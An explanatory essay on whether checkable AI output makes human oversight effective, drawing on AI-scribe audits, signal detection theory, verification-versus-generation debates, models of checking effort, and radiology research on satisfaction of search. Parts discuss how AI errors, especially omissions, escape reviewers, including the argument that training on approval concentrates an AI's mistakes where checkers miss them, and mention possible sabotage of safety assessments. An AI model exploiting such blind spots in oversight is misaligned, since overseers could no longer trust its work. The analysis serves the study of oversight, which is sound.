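# Does checkable output make human oversight of AI assistants effective?

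## What checkable output is and what oversight needs from it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person reviews what the system produces and can step in before it does harm. AI assistants are programs built on large language models that draft letters, medical notes, code and research reports. Overseeing them mostly means that a person checks what they write before anyone acts on it. Developers often try to simplify this work by making the output checkable, for instance by attaching a source to every sentence. The usual assumption is that a person who can verify an output will catch its errors.

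Suppose a hospital doctor is about to prescribe penicillin. An assistant has summarised the patient's record in twelve sentences, each linked to the note it came from. The doctor follows all twelve links and finds that every source supports its sentence. The record also contains a severe penicillin allergy, noted at an admission some years ago, but the summary doesn't mention it. The doctor has checked every sentence correctly and still missed the omission, because no link leads to the note about the allergy.

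That doctor is invented, but the error does happen. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial AI scribes (software that turns a consultation into a draft note) on the same 142 consultations. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe's note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Allergy and medication failures were the largest group in the audit, with 111 of 618 verified findings. In some of these, the scribe invented information. For example, in a chest-pain consultation the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy.

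### Checkable, checked, and acted on

Three claims about the doctor and the summary are easy to confuse: that the doctor could have checked it, that the doctor did check it, and that the check changed what happened to the patient.

Output is checkable, strictly, if a person with the available time, skill and sources could in principle find its errors, whether or not anyone does. The penicillin summary qualifies, since the full record is one window away. Some output seems checkable but isn't. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 AI systems that carry out research and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

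Checkable output may still go unchecked. Fox and colleagues note that the standard reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, point out that the physician is responsible for verifying a summary and would be liable for acting on a false one. Neither a signature nor a liability rule shows that anyone opened the record to check.

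A person who finds an error may have no power to act on it. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to do the job. Source links help with only part of the knowledge condition.

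*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as effective if it reliably reduces risk. Oversight removes an error only if every step succeeds, so most errors can remain even when most steps work fairly well. Suppose, for illustration, that people could in principle find 90% of the errors, properly check half of the outputs, notice 60% of the findable errors in those outputs, and get 90% of the noticed errors corrected in time. Oversight would then remove about 24% of the errors.

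### Wrong statements and omissions

A wrong statement is something the output asserts that is false. An omission is something that matters and is missing from the output. In radiology the counterparts are the false positive, an abnormality that the reader reports and that is not there, and the false negative, an abnormality that is there and that the reader does not report. (The mapping is a little loose. One summary in Kahl and colleagues' evaluation gave a patient's narrowed heart valve as "moderate" where the cardiology note had "severe". That is a wrong statement, but the harm comes from the severe disease the reader no longer sees.)

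A person can confirm what a summary states by looking up each statement, but finding what it leaves out requires reading the source, deciding what matters, and checking whether the summary includes it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases its omission detector on the last two steps. A sentence in the record counts as a candidate omission if it is salient, meaning that a clinician would probably have included it, and the summary does not cover it. The paper's data give an idea of the difference in work. Its 5,000 hospital admissions contain 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission, while our doctor had twelve links to follow.

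Judgements about which details matter can also be unreliable. For a companion paper, Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details. Without a written rubric, the models barely agreed beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 1 is perfect agreement). A checker can show that a statement is wrong by pointing to the source, but two competent people can disagree about whether a missing detail should have been included.

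How common omissions are relative to wrong statements depends heavily on who counts and how. In Kahl and colleagues' evaluation, ten physicians commenting on 147 chart summaries flagged missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%, and individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Fox and colleagues put omissions at 23% of verified failures in their scribe audit, compared with 54 to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. They also found that replacing a strict review instruction with a lenient one, with nothing else changed, raised the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%.

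Kahl and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both state that missing information is harder to detect than false information. The structure of the task makes this plausible, but neither paper measured it in people. The clearest measurements are of AI models. In Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI models compared flawed notes with versions that lacked the flaw. They scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered text, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. The same paper cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which errors were inserted on purpose and physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. People may therefore not share the models' weakness to the same degree.

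### Reading the counts

Most of the evidence about checking comes as a few standard measures, and an example shows how they can mislead. Suppose two people each check the same 1,000 summaries, 100 of which contain an error. (Two radiologists reading 1,000 images, 100 of them abnormal, would give the same arithmetic.)

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries flagged | 84 | 50 |
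| Flawed summaries passed | 16 | 50 |
| Sound summaries flagged | 144 | 21 |
| Sound summaries passed | 756 | 879 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 50% |
| Specificity | 84% | 97.7% |
| All judgements correct | 84% | 92.9% |
| Detection accuracy (d′) | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Sensitivity is the share of real abnormalities that a reader reports. For someone checking an assistant, this is the catch rate, the share of errors that the checker finds. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader correctly calls normal. Checker B has a higher percentage of correct judgements than the other checker, but has let through three times as many flawed summaries.

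Yet B is no worse than A at telling flawed from sound. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates detection accuracy from the reporting threshold, which is how much evidence a person wants before objecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work. With H for the share of flawed items flagged, FA for the share of sound items flagged, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, they are

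d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

For A, d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), and for B it is 0 − (−1.99); both equal 1.99. The threshold c is 0 for A and 0.99 for B. Radiology papers often report detection accuracy as the area under the ROC curve instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, it would be about 0.92 for both checkers.

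*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models as overseers, notes that a judge's score can change because the judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious. A warning on the screen that moves a person from B's column to A's raises the catch rate by 34 points and adds 123 false alarms, without making the person any better at spotting errors.

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on prevalence, the share of cases that contain an error. If one case in ten contains an error, A's threshold is best when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is close to best when the two are equally bad. As errors get rarer, the best threshold rises, so a sensible person checking a very reliable assistant will let through a larger share of its few errors, even if they check diligently.

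All of this assumes that somebody knows which 100 summaries are flawed, which is hard to establish when the flaw is an omission. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes, the kind that researchers use as an answer key, with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### Who relies on human checking

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended up to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.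 For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the postponed starting dates as December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

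Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The reference to "the output" is also a difficulty, because automation bias includes missing a problem because the machine didn't mention it, as well as following its advice against evidence the person could have used. The doctor who prescribes penicillin because the summary mentioned no allergy has relied on something that was not in the output. Article 14 can probably be read to include that case, but it doesn't require anyone to measure a catch rate, for omissions or for anything else.

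AI developers also rely on human checking in a more ambitious plan, which is to have AI do most alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend). OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (Leike, Schulman and Wu, 2022) argues that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", so human researchers would increasingly review the work of AI systems instead of doing their own. Whether checking is easier is disputed. Developers have since begun putting the plan into practice. Anthropic reported that its model Claude, working as an automated researcher, closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on a test of deception. Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours each, although the humans could not test and revise their proposals as Claude could.

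In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how this puts people in the position of a funding body judging the results of a grant. They argue that the resulting safety assessments could be badly wrong even if no AI system is attempting sabotage. Research results can also omit something important, as with the missing allergy. For example, every number in a results table may match its log file while the table leaves out nine runs that went the other way.

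### Why radiology, and where the comparison fails

Experiments on people checking language models are recent, but radiology researchers have measured performance on a related task for decades. Radiologists have everything they need in front of them and still miss abnormalities. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) cites a figure of 20 to 30% of breast cancers missed in screening. Eye-tracking studies traditionally divide misses into three roughly equal groups: abnormalities the reader never looks at, those the reader looks at for less than about half a second, and those the reader looks at for longer but still doesn't report. When an image contains several abnormalities, spotting one also makes radiologists likelier to miss another, an effect called satisfaction of search. Radiologists have also long worked with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that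 marks suspicious places for a human reader and is probably the closest older equivalent of an assistant's draft.

The comparison with radiologists has limits. A tumour has a location and an appearance in an image, but a reviewer has to go back to the record to find a missing sentence. Radiologists have years of training in how to search, and most people who check an assistant do not, so radiologists' catch rates probably overstate how many errors these people would catch. Tumours also do not adapt to the people looking for them, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even without any intent on the system's part.

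Radiology and AI oversight also differ in how errors come to light. A missed breast cancer often surfaces later, sometimes as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a reader called the screen normal. But Wolfe notes that a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and never come back to the researcher's attention. An error in a safety assessment of an advanced AI system might surface only after deployment, when it is too late for the correction to be useful. The targets are also much rarer in screening, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31% of scribe notes. Radiology's findings on very rare targets may therefore fit future assistants, if they become much more reliable, better than they fit the scribes in that audit.

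## When checking is easier than producing: the theoretical arguments

Plans that rely on human review usually appeal to a general principle, that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid. Another of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a visitor can quickly see whether it works. (Whether it also keeps passwords safe takes rather longer to establish.)

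Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's plan for AI-led alignment research, applies the principle to code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it themselves.

### Where the principle comes from

Much of the principle's authority comes from complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most researchers believe, but nobody has proved, that NP contains questions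 outside P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking one.

Factoring shows the difference on a small scale. Does 8,633 have a divisor between 2 and 92? A person working alone can try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and will succeed on the 24th, which is 89. A person who already has the 89 needs a single division, 8,633 ÷ 89 = 97. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the same task with two 1,000-digit primes. Checking the factors takes a split second, while recovering them from their product is practically impossible, and RSA encryption depends on that. (Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either. It could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.)

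The definition of NP guarantees a short proof only when the answer is yes. For example, a colouring can prove that three colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries on a map distinct. If three colours are not enough, nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every map.

### The dispute over the principle

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the argument from NP is close to circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the argument shows only that verification is easier than generation among problems chosen for easy verification. As a counterexample, Wentworth gives the problem of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Generating a solution is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but verifying one is impossible in general, because no procedure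 can determine for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

Commenters replied that this compares writing one program of your choice with judging every program anyone might write, which a checker doesn't have to do. Suppose a checker asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic. The checker can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Others pointed out that the halting example lacks the proof that a checker receives along with the answer for problems in NP.

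In a cleaner counterexample from the same discussion, a person can easily produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the product would apparently have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two, but not if the producer also supplies the primes.

Wentworth's example does refute the principle as a universal law, but we can learn little from it about how hard any particular medical summary or research report is to check. The replies show that a checker who can refuse work can often make checking easier by insisting on clear output with its evidence attached, which is a good argument for source links. But refusing unclear work helps only if the checker can see that it is unclear. The penicillin summary was short and clear, with a source for every sentence, so our doctor had no reason to send it back.

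The argument then moved to faults that a checker must rule out altogether. Wentworth held that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The reply was that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that people can readily confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out. For instance, laypeople could quickly recognise the trick in some entries to a contest for C programs with deliberately hidden faults, once someone had explained it. Leike made the same point about bugs, and it motivates research on AI critique and debate. Another commenter objected that fixing each reported flaw never shows that none remain, which seems right to methodical reviewers of any kind of work.

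Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defends the principle by drawing on experience of research rather than complexity theory. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Confirming that general relativity explains known observations takes physicists far less work than inventing the theory did. An engineer who can run experiments on a graphics chip can tell whether it works without being able to design it. Christiano thinks the same holds in nearly every field.

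Wentworth restated the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as an example. Wentworth argues that most things in an ordinary house are worse than they could be at a price the owner would gladly have paid. Owners don't notice the faults because they don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth argues that delegated alignment research would disappoint in the same way. One commenter replied that buying popular products still makes sense because they usually contain more good ideas than a buyer has time to understand. Another divided hard-to-check output into work that leaves the reviewer unsure, which they can reject, and work that they feel sure about while overlooking something. This commenter considered the second kind the dangerous one but expected it to be rare with a good reviewer.

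Part of the disagreement comes from confusing "checking is easier than producing" with "checking is easy". Christiano's defenders say he claims only the first, and that may well be enough for deciding whether to delegate work. But oversight depends on what share of errors checking catches, and checking can take a tenth as much effort as producing and still miss half the errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Reading it was surely easier than inventing it, and every step was on the page, but mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

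### Bounded and unbounded checks

The kind of check that a particular output allows matters more than the general principle. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer locally and with little effort, without redoing the work. One of Osano's examples is an eigenvector, a vector v that a matrix A stretches without turning, so that Av = λv for some number λ. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), someone might claim that (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is 3 × (1, 1), so even a student who could never have found the vector can confirm that the claim is true.

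An unbounded check has no equation to put the answer back into. Suppose a population has doubled every year for five years. An exponential model has it growing without limit, a logistic model has it levelling off, and both can fit the five years of data closely. Choosing between them takes knowledge of what limits the population. Osano argues that such a judgement needs about the competence that doing the work would have needed, and often more, "because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". Deciding whether a proof is valid is another of Osano's examples. Undergraduates who judge proofs may go by format and symbols instead of logic, according to research that Osano cites. (Formal proof checking, in which software verifies every step, makes that particular check bounded.)

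Osano argues for this distinction but does not measure it, and many real checks probably fall somewhere in between. The distinction applies to each question about an output, not to the output as a whole. The multiplication above confirms that (1, 1) is an eigenvector, but it doesn't show whether the list of eigenvectors is complete. Another is (1, −1), with λ = 1. In this case there is also a bounded check for the omission, because the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, 2 + 2 = 4, and a list containing only λ = 3 is short by 1. A patient's record has no such total. A source link gives the doctor a bounded check on each sentence of a summary, but checking whether the summary is complete is still unbounded.

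### One place or the whole record

A single entry in the record can show that a statement in the summary is wrong, as when the prescription gives a different dose. A single entry can also prove an omission, once somebody has found it. Ruling out omissions requires checking the whole record, because the missing item could be anywhere. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark about the same asymmetry in programming, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

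Reading a patient's record is not hard in the complexity theorist's sense, since the time it takes grows only in proportion to the record's length. But in a clinic, reading the whole record can still take too long. Someone who reads 20 random pages of a 200-page record has a 10% chance of finding the one page that mentions an allergy, and they still have to recognise that the allergy matters.

Some wrong statements are as hard to check as omissions. One page can refute "No known drug allergies", but confirming it takes the same search of the whole record as finding an omission. A link can lead at most to an earlier note that made the same claim, perhaps with the same mistake. So checking every sentence against its source works least well for sentences about what the record does not contain.

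### A worked example

Suppose a record holds 20 items that matter. An assistant's summary makes 18 statements, of which 17 correctly report items from the record and 1 is an invention. It therefore omits 3 items, and there are 4 errors in all. A reviewer catches wrong statements at a rate of 0.9 and omissions at a rate of 0.2. On average the review removes

0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 errors

out of 4. The reviewer has done very well on the task they probably think of as checking, and has still left 2.5 errors, of which 2.4 are omissions. Before the review the summary covered 85% of the items that matter, and afterwards it covers 88%.

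These rates are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Changing them shows which ones matter.

| Catch rate for wrong statements | Catch rate for omissions | Errors removed (of 4) | Omissions left (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Perfect source links might raise the catch rate for wrong statements from 0.9 to 1, which would remove only another 0.1 errors. Raising the catch rate for omissions by the same amount would remove another 0.3, because there are three times as many omissions. If the links also led the reviewer to stop reading the record, and the catch rate for omissions fell to 0, the review would remove fewer errors than before, even though it caught every wrong statement. Experiments can test whether links have that effect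 on people.

The row with two equal rates is there because physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. If that holds generally, the argument about omissions is much weaker, and the overall catch rate is the rate shared by both types of error.

The mix of errors matters as much as the rates at which a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 90% of wrong statements and 20% of omissions, the share of all errors caught is 0.2 + 0.7 × (the share that are wrong statements). In the audits of AI scribes, omissions made up between 23% and 86% of errors. If all the other errors were wrong statements, the same reviewer would catch 74% of errors when omissions were 23% of the total, and 30% when they were 86%. This calculation also counts all errors equally, although some, such as a missed penicillin allergy, are more serious than others.

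### What checking costs

So far the catch rates have been fixed, but a reviewer partly chooses them by deciding how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who wants to minimise the total time spent on a task, including the time someone later spends dealing with missed defects. An AI system's draft contains a defect with probability q. The worker takes κ minutes on average to find a defect if there is one, and the chance of not having found it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ). A defect takes R minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and c minutes to deal with later if they don't.

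Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute. After V minutes the next one turns up a defect with probability of about (q/κ)e^(−V/κ), and each find saves c − R minutes. Setting the expected saving equal to one minute gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below the threshold q†, the worker should not check at all. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to three error rates. It also includes a defect that takes 30 minutes to find instead of 5, as an omission in a long record might, which raises the threshold to about 5.1%.

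| Drafts with a defect | 5 minutes to find: time spent, catch rate | 30 minutes to find: time spent, catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes, 96% | 41.1 minutes, 75% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes, 58% | 0 minutes, 0% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes, 0% | 0 minutes, 0% |

The first column of results shows that a sensible worker's catch rate falls from 96% to zero as the assistant improves, even though the worker is neither lazy nor biased. Above the threshold, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect whatever the assistant's error rate, so a better assistant saves time but does not improve the final work. Making a defect harder to check for always lowers the catch rate, but does not always reduce the time spent checking. At an error rate of 20%, the worker spends longer looking for the harder defect and still misses more. At 2%, they look for the easy defect and ignore the hard one. If omissions take longer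 to find than other defects, a rational reviewer will stop looking for omissions before the others.

A worker may also be wrong about q, the error rate. In Lijo's model, a worker who underestimates it by some factor lets through more defects by the same factor, as long as they still check at all. Reviewers who judge an assistant by the errors they notice will tend to underestimate its error rate. The reviewer in the worked example sees 1.5 of every 4 errors, and would underestimate their number by a factor of about 2.7. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone must audit 352 consecutive drafts for errors, including omissions, and find none.

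Lijo tested the effect of overtrust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Its checking was also closer to all-or-nothing than the smooth formula implies.

Another weakness of the formula as a description of people is that it assumes anyone who looks for long enough will find the defect. Radiologists' eye movements suggest otherwise, since in about a third of misses they look at the abnormality for some time and still don't report it.

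### Who pays for the checking

The worker in Lijo's model treats the downstream losses from an error as their own, but in practice someone else often bears them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker whose gains and losses differ from the employer's, and who may therefore rationally check less than the employer wants. The benefit of checking in their model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the chance that the AI system gets the task right, so it shrinks towards zero as the system improves. A small change in the system's quality, or in the worker's ability to detect errors, can also move the worker from careful checking to none, so an employer who watches for a gradual decline may get no warning before checking stops.

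Employers could pay people to keep checking, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep overseers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort and catches 90% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. If 10% of drafts contain errors, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least about $11 to make checking worth the effort. If 1% of drafts contain errors, it must be at least about $111. In both cases, the employer pays most of the bonuses for drafts that were already correct.

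Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, conclude, oddly, that an organisation that wants human effort may do better to invest less in the AI system's reliability. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models the same tension between a system's accuracy and its user's effort. Both models imply that buying a better assistant can reduce the value of the human check that justified using it. Few organisations would choose a worse assistant for this reason, and they probably shouldn't if the assistant rarely makes serious errors.

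The volume of AI output adds to the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which encourages people to use unverified output. More accurate checking may not compensate for the added volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

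### Explanations that make checking cheaper

If people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, they should check more when checking is easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They measured overreliance, which is how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, but reduced it in harder mazes, where the explanation saved more effort. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check and when participants earned more for a correct answer. These results support the idea that people weigh effort against benefit better than the view that overreliance is an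 unavoidable bias, at least for mazes, where a person can follow the marked path and see whether it goes through a wall.

Effort is probably not the only influence on how much people check. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a proposed model of how people check AI advice, also predicts that people check less when the AI seems more reliable and when checking takes more effort. It adds that people check more when they trust their own ability to evaluate the evidence. Newcomers to a field could therefore check less because they have the least confidence in their ability to do so, even though they have the most to gain from checking.

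Most explanations do not make checking any easier. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An account of how the AI reached its answer, however faithful, usually doesn't let them do that. The paper's test is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Even a very inaccurate AI can meet this test if its answers are easy enough to check. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the correct answers and solve the rest unaided, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

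Two of their examples use highlighted text as the explanation, with opposite results. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which settles the question. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers yes and highlights phrases from the review that praise the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who inspects only the highlights will not find the mistake, because they leave out that verdict.

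Fok and Weld describe mazes as allowing only one-sided verification. A legal path proves that a way out exists, but an illegal path doesn't prove that there is none. They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest one. They conjecture that showing the path to the chosen exit would not help much, because the person can't tell whether another exit is closer, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would help. The equivalent for someone checking a summary would be to see what the assistant considered and left out, as well as what it included. Even that would not reveal an item the assistant never considered.

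The evidence Fok and Weld cite fits their argument closely. They list 29 combinations of study and task from earlier experiments. In the 5 where they judge that the explanation enabled verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining 3 the AI's answer and confidence score produced a similar gain without any explanation. However, the classification is retrospective and leaves room for judgement. Two of the studies had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, one with the help of arguments that other people had written and the other with a language model they could question. Fok and Weld count the language model, which succeeded, as enabling verification and the written arguments, which failed, as not enabling it. They may be right, but the results may have influenced the labels.

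## Laboratory studies of satisfaction of search in radiology

After finding one abnormality, radiologists miss others that they usually detect when those appear alone. This effect, called satisfaction of search, suggests that finding one error changes a reviewer's chance of finding the next. The worked example above left this out because it gave the reviewer fixed catch rates.

The term "satisfaction of search" dates from the 1960s and reflects a theory that readers stop looking once they have found something because they feel satisfied. According to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, nobody tested that theory for about 30 years. Psychologists took up the subject around 2010 and prefer the term "subsequent search misses" because it does not assume a cause.

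### One radiograph, read twice

Images that show two abnormalities may differ from images that show one in other ways, such as how cluttered they are, so comparing them is not a fair test. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues at the University of Iowa avoided this problem by using the same image twice.

Suppose a chest radiograph shows a rib fracture. The researchers make a copy and add a simulated lung nodule (a small round spot like one a tumour can produce) away from the fracture. Radiologists read both versions, as well as normal radiographs with and without a nodule, and report the abnormalities they see and how confident they are. The researchers discard every response about the nodule and compare how well the radiologists detected the fracture, and other "native" abnormalities already in the original radiographs, in the two versions.

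The fracture is identical with and without the nodule, so if readers miss it more often when the nodule is present, the nodule must be the cause. The researchers also count false positives on the normal radiographs. They need this count to separate detection accuracy from readers' threshold for reporting an abnormality.

In the first experiment of this kind, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, found that adding nodules reduced readers' average detection accuracy for the native abnormalities. A drop at least this large would occur about one time in 40 if the nodules made no difference (P = .025). The evidence was weaker when they pooled all the readers' responses into a single ROC curve (P = .08 for the area under it). A follow-up with ten readers found the effect again. Researchers have since reported it in abdominal and skeletal images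 and in scans of patients with multiple injuries. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect causes up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

The effect doesn't always appear, and its direction varies. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, Samuel and colleagues (1995) had eight radiologists read chest images and found the reverse of Berbaum's result. Native abnormalities made the nodules harder to detect, but not vice versa. The researchers concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones, whichever kind is the obvious one.

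Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, found no satisfaction-of-search effect when 15 trainee radiologists looked for subtle nodules in 51 CT scans, with and without other abnormalities. They suggest that the trainees found so few of the nodules to begin with that their detection rate had little room to fall.

### Missing an abnormality and declining to report it

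Radiologists can leave a second abnormality out of a report because they didn't recognise it, or because they wanted more evidence before mentioning it. Newer experiments point to the second explanation. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the original design with digital images instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest radiographs twice, once with an added nodule and once without, and half of the radiographs had a native abnormality. The nodule made no significant difference to detection accuracy (P = .93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else (P < .001).

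Berbaum's group had already seen this pattern in a study of chest CT, which shows the body as a stack of cross-sectional slices. Adding nodules to the scans did not change how accurately readers detected the abnormalities already there, but it raised their threshold for reporting.

When the group reanalysed its early film studies with modern methods, it found that readers had shown both lower accuracy and a stricter threshold. The original analyses had missed the stricter threshold. The following figures are invented to show how the two patterns differ. Suppose that in both, adding a nodule cuts the share of native abnormalities that readers report from 70% to 60%.

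| | No nodule | Nodule added, early film studies | Nodule added, 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native abnormalities reported | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Normal images called abnormal | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Detection accuracy (d′) | 1.81 | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| Reporting threshold (c) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The two patterns are equally bad for a patient with a second abnormality, but they call for different remedies. Readers in the last column can still tell normal from abnormal as well as before, so persuading them to mention doubtful findings would restore their catch rate, though it would also cause more false alarms. Readers in the middle column would need help seeing the abnormalities.

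Nobody knows why the pattern changed, though Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice are responsible. It is also unclear why finding a nodule would make a radiologist reluctant to report a fracture. Perhaps a doubtful second finding seems less worth reporting once the patient needs follow-up for the first, but these experiments weren't designed to test that.

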